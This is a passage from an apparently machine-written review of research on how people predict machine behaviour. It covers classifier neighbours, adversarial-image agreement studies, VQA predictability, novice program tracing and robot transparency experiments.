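People might instead have treated the neighbours as evidence of the right answer. Someone unsure what a photograph shows might reasonably guess "baseball" after seeing four baseball photographs beneath it. The wording of the question encouraged this, because people were asked whether the photograph was about baseball "in some way". An open field might not suggest baseball on its own, but could seem related to it when shown with pitchers and batters.

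*Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) found that people did lean on similar examples in this way. Its two experiments, with 349 participants, used a classifier that sometimes misread handwritten digits, such as mistaking a 6 for a 0. Some participants saw the three training images that best explained the classifier's answer, such as zeros that looked like sixes. Others saw three unrelated digits with their labels. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw the similar images rated the classifier's errors as more correct (1.82 compared with 1.62 in the first experiment, and 1.40 compared with 1.24 in the second). Everyone saw three extra images, so their presence alone can't explain the difference. But the ratings stayed low, so people still recognized most errors as errors.

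The effect of examples depends on which ones people see. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested 98 people with numerals from Kannada, an Indian script they did not know. People gave the classifier's errors a correctness rating of 2.83 when the examples were the nearest neighbours, and 2.49 when the examples were more typical of the numeral the classifier had named. Ratings of correct answers hardly changed.

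In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found something similar with photographs of birds. In earlier work they cite, people who saw examples only from the species a classifier had named accepted 81.5% of its wrong answers. In their own experiment with 60 people, showing examples from several likely species raised the share of correct decisions from 55% to 65%.

Participants in these studies saw the classifier's answer and judged whether it was right, and most had no expertise in Kannada numerals or birds. In the baseball experiment, people labelled the photographs themselves, in a category they knew well. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, found that people had more trouble telling a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones with Kannada numerals than with familiar digits. Neighbours might therefore influence people's judgements about baseball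 less.

A third possibility is that people mixed up the two questions, which came one after the other in almost the same words. Some participants may have answered the first with their prediction of the classifier's answer. Even without such a mix-up, one viewpoint can affect people's answers about another. Marshall, Gollwitzer and Santos (2018), in *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?*, asked people how many squares they could see in a picture. People answered less accurately when a figure in the picture faced only some of the squares, and an arrow had the same effect.

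However, the controls answered the same two questions, and their own labels remained about 98% correct even though they often predicted that the classifier would disagree with them. Confusion could therefore explain the results only if the neighbours made it more likely. The neighbours might have done this by drawing people's attention to the classifier, which would fit the change in people's comments.

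The most likely explanation for most of the additional mistakes seems to be that people used the neighbours as evidence. This would explain why mistakes were concentrated where the neighbours came from the wrong category, and it can have a large effect on a photograph that people find easy on its own. The other two explanations may also have contributed, as may a real shift toward the classifier's way of judging.

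### An experiment that would separate them

A better test could start with photographs for which the neighbours and the classifier indicate different labels. The table shows where each kind of influence would make people mislabel photographs more often than controls do.

| Classifier's label | Category of most neighbours | If people follow the neighbours | If people shift toward the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
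| Right | Right | No additional mistakes | No additional mistakes |
| Right | Wrong | Additional mistakes | No additional mistakes |
| Wrong | Right | No additional mistakes | Additional mistakes |
| Wrong | Wrong | Additional mistakes | Additional mistakes |

The second and third rows matter most. If additional mistakes occurred only in the second and last rows, people would be following the neighbours rather than the classifier. Additional mistakes in the third row would be hard to explain without some influence from the classifier, since the neighbours would suggest the right answer. Glasgow and colleagues' data may already contain enough photographs of each kind for a preliminary analysis.

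To separate the three explanations, the researchers could vary what they tell people and what they ask:

- One group would only label photographs. The researchers would say that the pictures underneath were chosen at random and would not mention a classifier. If people still made more mistakes than controls, the neighbours would be changing how the photographs looked to them, since these people would have no reason to treat the neighbours as evidence.
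- A second group would also only label photographs, but would learn that a program had picked the pictures underneath for their similarity. Any additional mistakes beyond those of the first group would suggest that people were using the neighbours as evidence.
- A third group would label the photographs and predict the classifier, as in the original experiment.
- A fourth group would do the same, but with the two questions on separate, differently coloured screens and a payment for each correct answer to either. If this group made fewer labelling mistakes than the third, some people in the original experiment had probably confused the questions.

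Everyone would then label a final set of new photographs without neighbours. If the people who had predicted the classifier now made its mistakes more often than the other groups did, this would be much stronger evidence of judgement shift, because the neighbours could no longer influence them directly. The two prediction groups would also predict the classifier's answers for these photographs, which would show whether they had learned something about it or had depended on the clue.

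The choice of neighbours could be improved too. *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities* (Rhodes, Cutler and Moon, 2022) describes a way to measure how similar two items are for a particular random forest. If each item votes for its own label, weighted by its similarity to the item being classified, the result exactly matches the prediction of the forest's trees that did not train on that item. Four neighbours chosen by this measure should reflect the baseball classifier's decision better than four chosen from the map. Comparing the two sets would show how much the map limited people's predictions. However, the final block without neighbours would become even more important, because people could predict the classifier very well just by counting the neighbours' labels.

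The researchers would need to report correctly predicted errors and false alarms separately, and to compare each person's labels with their predictions. The label and prediction scores should come from different photographs, because when people project their own labels onto the classifier, any mistakes they share with it automatically improve their predictions. The researchers would also need a few hundred photographs, with each person seeing only some of them, so that two unusual photographs could not account for a third of the effect.

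The experiment could include one more group, which would see no neighbours but be told to work out each answer from the features the classifier is likely to use. Any participants in the baseball experiment who reasoned this way did so without being asked, so their results can't show how well people would predict a machine if they were told to think like it.

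## Asking people to think like a machine

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) described to people a machine that can identify pictures but sometimes gives surprising answers. They asked people to guess which label the machine had given and told them to "think like a machine", an instruction missing from the baseball experiment. Such an instruction might help if premise 5 is correct that people predict a machine's errors better by adopting part of its way of judging than by projecting their own.

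Adversarial images are pictures designed to make a classifier answer wrongly or strangely. Zhou and Firestone took theirs from earlier research. Some were abstract patterns that a classifier confidently labelled as familiar objects. Others were ordinary pictures, altered so that the classifier's label changed but the subject was still obvious to a person. The classifiers are now mainly of historical interest, and AlexNet, which labelled the patterns in the first experiments, dates from 2012.

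### From two labels to 48

In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 patterns one at a time. Each pattern came with two labels, the classifier's own and one drawn at random from the other patterns' labels. People chose the classifier's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

A random alternative can make the choice easy. For example, AlexNet labelled a round golden blob "bagel", and someone choosing between "bagel" and "pinwheel" can get this right from the colour alone. Zhou and Firestone therefore ran a second experiment in which the alternative was the classifier's second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel". Agreement fell to 62%.

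The other experiments changed the pictures or the task. The table shows the average agreement in all eight, as calculated from the original data by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

| Experiment | Task | Average agreement | Guessing | People counted as above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patterns: classifier's label or a random one | 74% | 50% | 98% |
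| 2 | Patterns: classifier's first or second choice | 62% | 50% | 91% |
| 3a | Patterns: predict the machine, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% | 88% |
| 3b | Patterns: "What is this?", 48 labels | 10.0% | 2.1% | 90% |
| 4 | Match a label to one of eight pictures resembling television static | 29% | 12.5% | 81% |
| 5 | Altered digits: choose among the nine other digits | 16% | 11% | 89% |
| 6 | Photographs altered in one corner: two labels | 73% | 50% | 87% |
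| 7 | Objects with an altered surface: two labels | 60% | 50% | 83% |

Zhou and Firestone emphasized the percentages in the last column, which are easy to misread. With 48 labels, a person who guesses will match the classifier on one picture in 48 on average, so anyone with two matches counted as above chance, as did half of the people with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of people would pass this test by guessing. The 88% and 90% show only that most people did better than guessing. The average person matched the classifier on about five pictures out of 48, and none of the 335 people in experiments 3a and 3b matched it on half of them.

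### The same answers without the instruction

Experiments 3a and 3b gave different people the same patterns and the same 48 labels. People in 3a predicted the machine's label, while those in 3b answered "What is this?" with their own choice of label. The people in 3a matched the machine on an average of 4.86 patterns, and those in 3b on 4.78.

Experiment 3a measured people's predictions (p), and experiment 3b measured their own answers (o). Both matched the classifier's answers (m) equally often. If thinking like a machine had helped people predict the classifier, the predictions in 3a should have matched more often than the answers in 3b.

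The simplest explanation is that everyone looked for the label that the pattern most resembled, and the people in 3a assumed that the machine would choose it too, which is projection. This worked on some patterns because people and the classifier responded to some of the same features. For example, people usually agreed with the label "chainlink fence" because the pattern looked like a chain-link fence. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people's success did not depend on being told to predict a machine and reflected a more general agreement with its labels.

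The experiments were large enough to rule out a big benefit from the instruction. If people's scores varied about as much as they would with an independent 10% chance of matching on each choice, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.4 pictures in 48 to a gain of about 0.5.

However, similar averages don't prove that people reasoned the same way. People in 3a and 3b could have matched the classifier on different patterns and for different reasons. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019), a blog post that also reworks the original data, points out that none of the experiments can show whether people predicting the machine were doing anything other than labelling the pictures. Comparing the two groups' choices pattern by pattern would be a start. If both groups chose the same labels, wrong ones as well as right ones, there would be little reason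 to think the instruction had changed anything.

People also learned nothing about how the classifier worked, and did not find out after each picture whether they had guessed correctly. In terms of the two accounts of how people predict other minds, they had no theory of the machine to apply, so they could only simulate it with their own perception. The comparison therefore shows that telling people to think like a machine has little effect when they don't know how the machine works, but it doesn't test what they could do if they knew more.

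Everyone also had to choose from the machine's own list of labels. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that this restriction matters. AlexNet labelled one pattern "crossword puzzle". A person free to say anything might describe black, white and grey bars on a swirling background, but AlexNet could not. When people have to pick from the same kind of list, they may also find "crossword puzzle" the best choice, even though they can see that the picture isn't one. The list can bring people's answers closer to the classifier's without any reasoning about the classifier. The list may also be one of the more useful things to know about a machine, as with the classifiers that had to pick a breed of dog.

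### When a person's own answer is ruled out

People could not rely on projection in the same way in experiments 5 to 7, because they weren't allowed to give the obvious answer. They might see a handwritten 4 and have to say which other digit the classifier had mistaken it for. These tasks come closer to machine-perspective reasoning, since people have to set aside what the picture shows and look for what misled the classifier.

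People showed little sign of being able to do this with digits. They agreed with the classifier 16% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* found that "8" was by far the most common answer, regardless of the classifier's answer, and that only 15% of people scored reliably above chance. People may have chosen "8" so often because it is the easiest digit to imagine in a distorted picture of another digit.

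People did much better with photographs altered in one corner, choosing the classifier's label 73% of the time. In one case, they saw a subway train that the classifier had labelled "milk can" and chose between that label and a random one, with example photographs of both objects. But the altered patch sometimes looked like a tiny version of the object the classifier named, so people could recognize it. The clues were vaguer on objects with an altered surface, such as an orange that the classifier labelled "power drill", and people chose the classifier's label only 60% of the time.

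People can sometimes find the feature behind a strange answer once they know that the answer was strange. This could help someone explain a mistake afterwards, but it is less useful for predicting one, because Zhou and Firestone used only pictures that had produced surprising answers and told people so. Someone checking a classifier's answers must first identify which are likely to be wrong. The experiments included no correct answers that people could have mistaken for errors, so we can't compare the results with the always-right baseline.

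### How far the agreement extends

If people in experiment 3a were projecting, their success depended on how similar their perception was to the classifier's. Dujmović and colleagues argue that the two had very little in common. In that experiment, the classifier's label was people's most popular choice for only a quarter of the patterns. A few patterns, such as the fence, clearly showed the object the classifier named. Others had a colour or a curve that fitted several labels, including the classifier's, equally well.

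To test this, Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the patterns and offered people four labels for each, so guessing would match the classifier's label 25% of the time. When the other three labels were random, people chose the classifier's label 49.8% of the time on average. When the researchers picked alternatives that fitted the pattern equally well, the average fell to 28.5%. For example, the classifier labelled a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The classifier had been more than 99% confident in its labels when choosing from all 1,000 possible labels.

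Agreement also depended on which patterns people saw. The researchers showed 100 people five patterns that the classifier had given the same label, and asked which looked most and which looked least like the labelled object. Other people then labelled the chosen patterns. They agreed with the classifier well above chance on the patterns judged most like the object, but below chance on those judged least like it, although the classifier was equally confident about both. For a new set of pictures resembling television static, agreement was at chance overall and not reliably higher for any single picture.

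Dujmović and colleagues tested whether people fail to match a classifier because its answers are peculiar to it. They found 20 patterns that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. When the alternative labels were plausible, people chose the networks' label slightly less often than chance. People agreed with one another more than with the networks, which suggests that they were responding to different features from the networks rather than just guessing.

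People in these experiments seem to have labelled the pictures without being told to predict a machine's labels. The results therefore show how badly projection can fail, but not whether people could do better by reasoning about the classifier.

Firestone reviewed the critique by Dujmović and colleagues for the journal *eLife*, which published his comments and their replies. He said that he and Zhou were testing an earlier description of such patterns as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and that any agreement above chance counts against it. He compared this to a diet on which 95% of people lose some weight, which nobody could call completely ineffective even if most people lost very little. He also objected that Dujmović's team had picked alternative labels that looked right to them, so naturally other people found them convincing. He accepted that people had performed at chance on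 the new static-like pictures, but suspected that this reflected the limits of human eyesight.

In reply, Dujmović and colleagues pointed out that Zhou and Firestone had also written of "surprisingly universal agreement" and had claimed that people recognized more than superficial features. In response to the reviews, Dujmović's team removed the phrase "statistically unsound", let other people choose the most and least recognizable patterns, and added the experiment with ten networks. An earlier conference paper by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) had a blunter title, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*.

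Both sides can be right about their main point, since agreement can be real but small. Its size matters more to someone who needs to predict a classifier. A person who can tell that "volcano" is more likely than "bagel", but not that it is more likely than "table lamp", knows something about the classifier but will often fail to predict its answer.

### Newer models

Researchers still disagree about how much people and vision models have in common. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that slight image changes that mislead networks can also influence people's judgements. This effect is much weaker than a confident mistake. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) argues that human vision has no known equivalent of adversarial images, and that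 the mistakes people make with difficult or ambiguous pictures and with visual illusions are different phenomena.

Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) discusses a related argument by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers (one of Zhou and Firestone's critics) and his colleagues. They think there is only weak evidence that networks recognize objects as people do, because researchers have rarely put the idea through tests it would probably fail if it were false. Many researchers infer it from networks' success at naming objects.

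Newer models sometimes do badly on the same pictures as people, as VGGT did, and sometimes fail on pictures people find easy, as GPT-6 Astra did with the direction of a gaze. Projection therefore has to be tested for each model and task, and the 74% agreement with AlexNet is weak evidence of how well it works for a model released in 2026.

### Learning a model's habits from 50 examples

In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) gave people information about how the machine behaved, which Zhou and Firestone's participants did not have. The machine was a visual question answering model, which received a picture and a typed question and chose one of 1,000 possible answers. It was competitive at the time but answered only 62% of questions correctly on a standard test, compared with 83% for people.

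The model's mistakes followed patterns. When asked for the colour of a small object, it might give the main colour of the whole scene. It often answered "2" to counting questions because it had no real way of counting. It also had to answer questions that made no sense. When asked what the people were doing in a picture without people, it tended to name a plausible activity for the scene, such as eating.

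In the first test, 88 people saw a picture and a question, and predicted whether an AI model would answer correctly. They knew only that it had learned to answer questions about pictures. Their predictions were right 59.9% of the time, slightly less than the 61.5% they would have scored by always predicting a correct answer. They expected the model to succeed 75.5% of the time. These three figures imply that they foresaw about 30% of its errors and wrongly predicted errors on about 21% of its correct answers. The 30% is close to what Yang and colleagues found for people without explanations. People were especially optimistic about counting questions, which the model was bad at but people usually find easy, as one would expect if they were projecting their own abilities onto it.

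In the next experiment, each person saw 100 pictures, all with the same question, such as "Is it raining?" or "What room is this?" In one task, people predicted whether the model would be right, and in the other, they predicted its exact answer. Some people received feedback on the first 50 pictures, along with a running score, and could scroll back through earlier results. Nobody received feedback on the last 50, which served as the test.

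| Task | Without feedback | With feedback | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict right or wrong | 62.7% | 75.8% | 58.3% (always right) |
| Name the exact answer | 21.3% | 51.1% | 31.4% (the model's usual answer to that question) |

People who had received feedback beat both baselines by more than 17 percentage points. Feedback also helped far more than in Bos and colleagues' experiment. This model had strong patterns in its answers, and seeing the same question repeatedly probably made them easier to notice.

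The result for right-or-wrong predictions may overstate how well people can predict the model's errors, though. The 58.3% baseline is an average over seven questions, and the model could have done much worse on some than on others. A person who learned only that the model usually failed on their question could have beaten the baseline by predicting failure every time, without knowing which pictures it would get wrong.

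The result for exact answers is more convincing because its baseline already accounts for the answer the model gives most often to each question. To beat it by almost 20 points, people had to connect differences between pictures with differences between answers. For example, they realized that the model couldn't count people precisely and based its number on the general layout of the scene. Most of the pictures in this task probably had nothing to do with the question, so people often had no sensible answer of their own to project onto the model. If someone sees a picture without an umbrella and correctly predicts that the model will call the umbrella black, they are relying on what they have learned about the model.

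This gives premise 5 limited support. Only 28 people took part, split between two tasks, with and without feedback, so each group had about seven people. They had to predict a model with obvious quirks, and the test used the same question as the training. In informal studies, Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that people's ability to predict one such model carried over to another. They also gave two experts a short version of the task. A researcher who worked on visual question answering was 80% accurate at predicting whether the model would succeed, and a researcher from another area of computer vision was 60% accurate. With one person of each kind, this evidence is only anecdotal, but it suggests that general technical knowledge may help less than experience with a particular kind of model.

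The researchers also trained people with groups of 4 to 16 pictures to which the model had given the same answer, and asked them to guess that answer. They were right 68.7% of the time during training, compared with 49.3% for people who trained on single pictures. But on a later test with single pictures, people who had trained on groups scored 41.6%, while those who had trained on single pictures scored 51.1%. The groups made it easier to see what the pictures had in common, but people learned less about how to judge a new picture on its own. The same could be true of the neighbouring photographs in the baseball experiment.

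### When explanations help

Other people in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study received an explanation with each picture as well as feedback during training. One kind showed how confident the model was in each of its top five answers, without showing the answers. Two others mapped the parts of the picture that had most influenced the model, and one of these also marked the important words in the question. None reliably improved people's predictions more than feedback alone did, and some scores were lower. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there. A follow-up paper, *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), again reports that training helped people predict the model but explanations did not.

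The model's confidence did contain useful information. A small neural network given the model's probabilities for all 1,000 answers predicted the model's success with 81% accuracy, though it had learned from about 81,000 examples. A rule based only on the model's confidence in its top answer reached 60%. So a display of confidence may leave out much of the useful information, and people may not be able to use the rest after seeing 50 examples.

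Maps did help people foresee errors in Yang and colleagues' experiments, where nobody received feedback. Perhaps a map is useful mainly as a warning to people who have no other reason to doubt the model, and adds little once they have seen it fail. But maps can also mislead people about what kind of mistake to expect. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed 150 people pictures that a classifier had mislabelled, along with the correct labels, and asked them to pick the wrong label the classifier had given. People who also saw maps did roughly 10% worse.

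*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin et al., 2022) tested 1,150 people on three tasks. Participants studied examples of a classifier's answers with explanations, then predicted its answers to new pictures. The explanations helped when the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, but not on a harder set of ordinary photographs. If a map of the regions a classifier relies on keeps highlighting snow, people can put the rule into words and apply it to the next picture. If the classifier relies on a mixture of features that have no names, a map can show where those features are but not what they are.

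## Learning a machine's rules

Few image classifiers follow a rule as simple as telling huskies from wolves by the snow. But an ordinary computer program consists entirely of rules that anyone who knows the programming language can read. If people can ever form an accurate mental model of a machine by knowing how it works, they should be able to do so for programs.

### Thinking like a computer on purpose

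The mathematician Seymour Papert helped create Logo, a programming language in which children type commands to steer a "Turtle", a small robot or a marker on a screen. Critics worried that children would take the computer as a model and start to think mechanically. In *Mindstorms*, Papert (1980) agreed that computers could strongly influence how people think, but he wanted to use that influence. He designed activities to teach children "the art of deliberately thinking like a computer", by which he meant working through a problem literally and step by step.

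His first reason was that some problems call for this approach, and he thought that some children struggled with grammar or mathematics because they couldn't see the point of thinking this way. His second and more important reason was that children who imitate mechanical thinking on purpose learn what it is and how it differs from other ways of thinking, so they can choose the way that suits the problem. Contact with computers could therefore counteract mechanical thinking.

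In effect, Papert claimed that machine-perspective reasoning protects people from judgement shift. This is plausible, because people who know they have adopted a machine's way of working for a task are better able to stop. But his evidence was his own observation of children, who had lively conversations about what they knew as they tried to turn it into a program. He admitted that the effect was not inevitable. Most children who used computers at the time were playing games, doing drills or writing simple programs, and he saw little such reflection among them.

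Programming the Turtle also starts with something like projection. Papert noted that children first have to think about how they themselves do what they want the Turtle to do. A child who wants it to draw a square might walk in a square and notice that this takes four straight lines and four quarter turns. The Turtle carries out commands literally, so if the child leaves out a turn, the drawing comes out wrong, and the child can find the difference between what they did and what they told the Turtle to do.

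### The hidden mind in the program

Many beginners don't expect a computer to take their instructions literally. Pea (1986), in *Language-independent conceptual "bugs" in novice programming*, described mistakes that novices from primary school to college make in any programming language. He traced these mistakes to a "superbug", the default assumption that a hidden mind in the language can intelligently interpret what the programmer writes. This assumption is a form of what Mueller (2020) later called cognitive anthropomorphism.

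Pea divided the mistakes into three classes, which Chandler (2014), in *Conceptual understandings of novice programmers*, defines in plain terms:

- Parallelism is the assumption that different lines of a program can be active at the same time. Suppose a game has a line near the start that prints "You win" if the score is 10. A novice may expect the message to appear whenever the score gets there, but the computer checks the score only when it reaches that line.
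- Intentionality is the belief that a program has foresight. A novice may expect a program to ask for a missing price because a later line needs it.
- Egocentrism is the assumption that the code contains more of the programmer's meaning than it does. A novice may leave out a step because it seems too obvious to write down.

Egocentrism makes it hard for programmers to see what their code will do, because they know what they want it to do. Similarly, Epley and colleagues' students knew what Tom meant, and this affected their predictions of how his friend would understand him.

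The consequences differ from those with a classifier, though. A working computer follows a program's rules every time, so an error in a program is usually a difference between what the code does and what the programmer wanted. Programmers who read their own intentions into the code will expect it to work where it doesn't.

Novices can avoid these mistakes without understanding electronics. The education researcher Benedict du Boulay used the term "notional machine" for the idealized computer that learners must understand to program. Sorva (2012) notes that students struggle to form good mental models of it. For a simple program, the notional machine can be a set of named boxes that each hold one value, plus a pointer to the next line. A real computer is far more complicated, but these are enough to predict what the program will print.

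### One program, two readings

Xie, Nelson and Ko (2018), in *An Explicit Strategy to Scaffold Novice Program Tracing*, gave students a short practice program in the language Java. In simplified form, it does this:

```
1  x = 1
2  y = 2
3  z = x
4  x = y
5  y = z
6  print x + y
7  print z + y
8  print x + y + z
```

In Java, the equals sign is a command to copy the value on the right into the box named on the left. Once the computer has copied the value, the two boxes have no further connection. But a novice who remembers equations from school might think line 3 keeps z equal to x even if x changes later. The table shows both readings from line 3 onwards.

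| Line | Computer | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| 3: z = x | x is 1, y is 2, z is 1 | x is 1, y is 2, z is 1 |
| 4: x = y | x is 2, y is 2, z is 1 | x is 2, y is 2, z is 2 |
| 5: y = z | x is 2, y is 1, z is 1 | x is 2, y is 2, z is 2 |
| 6: print x + y | 3 | 4 |
| 7: print z + y | 2 | 4 |
| 8: print x + y + z | 4 | 6 |

The two readings first differ at line 4. The novice thinks that line 3 is still in force and so changes z along with x, which is an example of parallelism. This one misunderstanding makes all three of the novice's predictions wrong, even though the arithmetic is correct. The same mental model would give correct predictions for a spreadsheet, where a cell that refers to another cell does change along with it.

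An experienced programmer would recognize lines 3 to 5 as a way to swap the values of x and y, using z to hold the old value of x. A beginner trying to do the same might write only "x = y" and then "y = x". The first command replaces the 1 in x with a 2, and the second copies that 2 back into y, so both boxes end up with 2. This is an example of egocentrism, because the code looks like a swap to someone who has a swap in mind, but that intention is nowhere in the code.

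### Teaching students to trace code

Xie and colleagues tested whether a few minutes of instruction could make students better at this kind of tracing. They wanted a strategy to help novices "embody the computer", so their study is one of the most direct tests of machine-perspective reasoning.

The 24 students were taking a first university programming course. After some cancellations, 13 were in the group that learned the strategy and 11 were in the control group. The researchers spent about five minutes teaching the first group to find where the program starts, carry out each line according to Java's rules, and keep a "memory table" on paper. When a value changed, students crossed it out and wrote in the new one. The control group used whatever methods they already had. Everyone then predicted the output of six programs while thinking aloud.

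In some of the programs, going by what the words seemed to mean led to wrong answers. One program takes its names and values from "Old MacDonald Had a Farm" but puts them in the wrong places. The name "old" holds the text "macdonald", and the name "macdonald" holds the text "there". The first line of output is "here macdonald had a there!", which a student can predict only by ignoring the song and following the values.

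Students who learned the strategy scored 30.0 points out of 36 on average, and controls scored 24.6. With a difference of this size (Cohen's d = 0.72), a randomly chosen student from the strategy group has about a 70% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen control. Sixteen students later reported their grades in an exam they took three to six days after the session. Those who had learned the strategy averaged 91.5 out of 100, compared with 84.5 for controls, but this difference was not statistically significant.

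The main result is also fragile. Its p-value was 0.049 in a test for improvement only, and would have been about 0.10 in a test for a difference in either direction. The strategy group had slightly more programming experience, although the controls were more confident in their ability. The researchers also helped the strategy group with the first problem, mostly by repeating the written instructions. Xie and colleagues say other researchers need to replicate the study.

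The students' comments help explain how the strategy may have worked. The control student with the lowest reported score, 9 points, tried to understand each program's overall purpose and translate it into English, which left him unable to answer half of the problems. In one program, he read "5!" as a factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. The program had only added 2 and 3 and put an exclamation mark after the result.

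The lowest scorer in the strategy group got 22 points. He correctly worked out that one part of a program printed nothing, then skipped the next use of that part because he assumed it would print nothing too. It would have printed something, because it started with a different value. He had learned a procedure for following the computer but departed from it when he thought a step didn't matter.

In Zhou and Firestone's experiments, telling people to think like a machine made no measurable difference to how often they matched the classifier. Unlike those people, Xie and colleagues' students already knew some of the machine's rules and learned a procedure for applying them. The procedure couldn't supply rules they didn't know, and weaker students in both groups made mistakes because of gaps in their knowledge of Java. The procedure also combined instructions that kept students from skipping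 lines with a table that kept them from forgetting values, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

### Three ways to confuse a robot

A robot that talks and turns its head can lead people to predict its behaviour as they would a person's. In *Why robots should be technical*, Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues (2020) argue that this gives users a faulty mental model, and that designers should explain a robot's technical workings instead of imitating human behaviour.

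The robot in their study could learn the names of objects. A user told it to learn an object, held a cup in front of its camera and said, "This is cup." The robot depended on three rules that the user might not know. It identified objects only by printed patterns, similar to QR codes, attached to them. It accepted only certain sentences, and it followed a fixed sequence of steps, which programmers call a state machine.

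The researchers filmed one failure for each rule. In the first video, the user held the cup so that the camera couldn't see the pattern. In the second, the user said "It is a cup" instead of "This is a cup". In the third, the user named the cup before showing it. A human pupil would have coped easily with all three, so someone who assumed the robot had the same abilities as they did would have had no reason to expect it to fail.

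In an online survey, 122 people watched the videos and explained what had gone wrong. One group first saw an instruction video about how the robot worked. A second saw a display of the robot's internal state during each interaction, with its camera picture, the words it had recognized and an icon for the current step. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

People who received both kinds of help explained significantly more failures than any other group. Neither kind alone made a reliable difference overall, although the instruction video seemed to help people explain the failure with the hidden pattern. That failure was also much easier to explain than the other two, perhaps because people could see the problem on screen and already knew how QR codes work.

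The tracing experiment suggests one reason people needed both. To work out what a program will do next, a person has to know its rules and the current values of its variables. The instruction video supplied rules, and the display supplied something like Xie and colleagues' memory table. Someone who knows that the robot accepts only certain sentences still has to find out how it handled a particular one. A red speech bubble on the display means little to someone who doesn't know that the robot checks sentences against a list of patterns.

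At the end, people rated how human-like the robot seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who had explained all three failures rated it about 0.8 points lower than those who had explained none. They didn't like it any less or think it less intelligent, and they rated it as easier to use. People's general comfort with technology made no difference to how many failures they explained.

This fits the idea that people understand a robot better when they stop thinking of it as a person, but it doesn't establish that the change in thinking causes the better understanding. Understanding the failures may instead have made the robot seem less human. The instruction video may also have affected the ratings directly, because its makers avoided phrases such as "the robot hears the user". In each failure video, the robot announced that something had gone wrong, so the study measured how well people could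 explain failures rather than predict them.

### More knowledge without more success

In a follow-up study, *Improving HRI Through Robot Architecture Transparency* (Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2021; HRI stands for human-robot interaction), 81 participants worked with a simulated robot themselves. They had up to 30 minutes to teach it the names of three areas in an apartment. They had to move a figure into the robot's view, type a command to make the robot follow the figure, lead it to the right place and then tell it that they had arrived.

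Everyone first watched an introduction of more than eight minutes to the robot's architecture, the way its parts fit together to control what it does. Each of the robot's behaviours had conditions to meet, such as having a person in view. Some participants then built the sequence of behaviours in a visual editor, while the rest watched a video about how to teach the robot. During the task, half the participants also saw a live display of which conditions the robot had met.

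Afterwards, the researchers tested what people knew about the architecture. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%. People who had neither used the editor nor seen the live display scored 39%, which suggests they had learned very little from the introduction. Those who had done both scored 52%. Across all groups, using the editor clearly improved knowledge, while the live display did not.

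The live display may have helped people do the task, though it didn't measurably increase their knowledge. About 81% of people who saw only the display taught the robot all three areas, compared with 65% of those who had neither form of help. Training with the editor increased people's knowledge but didn't make them more successful, as only 60% of each group that used it taught the robot all three areas.

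Hindemith and colleagues nevertheless conclude that knowledge of the architecture improves interaction, because people who succeeded scored higher on the knowledge test than those who failed. But people took the test after the task, and those who had watched the robot work properly had more chances to learn how it worked, so success could have produced the knowledge. It is also hard to interpret the finding that the editor didn't improve success. Of the 18 people who failed to teach the robot even one area, 14 were in groups that used the editor, and many of them had trouble with the editor itself. They might have done better with the same knowledge and more time.

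People who saw the robot as less human-like were also more likely to succeed. The researchers think treating the robot as human led people to fail, but acknowledge that failing may have led people to see it as human. The paper gives the p-value as 0.0518 in the text and 0.0158 in a table, so it is unclear whether the result meets the usual threshold of 0.05.

The mistakes people made are more informative. Some chatted with the robot as if it would always answer, perhaps because they entered commands in a box that looked like a messaging app. Others got the robot to follow them to the right place but never told it that they had arrived. After leading someone to the kitchen, a person may think it obvious that the kitchen is the destination. Pea's concept of egocentrism describes this well, because the users had the instruction in mind but never gave it to the robot.

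### Errors that people can learn

A mental model of a system includes both how it works and when it fails. Bansal and colleagues studied only how people learn when a system fails, using a game that gave players no way to work out how the system worked. An AI adviser called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, and players could accept its answer or press a button to get the correct one. The researchers had decided at random which objects were defective, so players couldn't judge the objects for themselves. With no judgments of their own to project onto Marvin, players could do well only by learning from feedback which objects it got wrong.

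Marvin's mistakes depended on the objects' visible properties. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One player first learned to reject Marvin's answers for small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to reject those too. After another loss on a small red circle, the player realized that colour didn't matter. From about the 45th round on, this player made far fewer mistakes.

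The researchers varied how simple the pattern was. Players earned more when the errors fitted one description, such as "red and square", than when they fitted either of two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". They generally did worse when the objects had more visible properties, because they had more possible patterns to consider.

The other change was to how regular the errors were. In the most regular version, Marvin was always wrong about objects that fitted the pattern and always right about the rest. In the other versions, it was sometimes right about objects that fitted or sometimes wrong about objects that didn't. Pressing the button earned nothing. If q is the chance that Marvin is wrong, the four-cent reward and 16-cent penalty described earlier give an average gain from accepting, in cents, of

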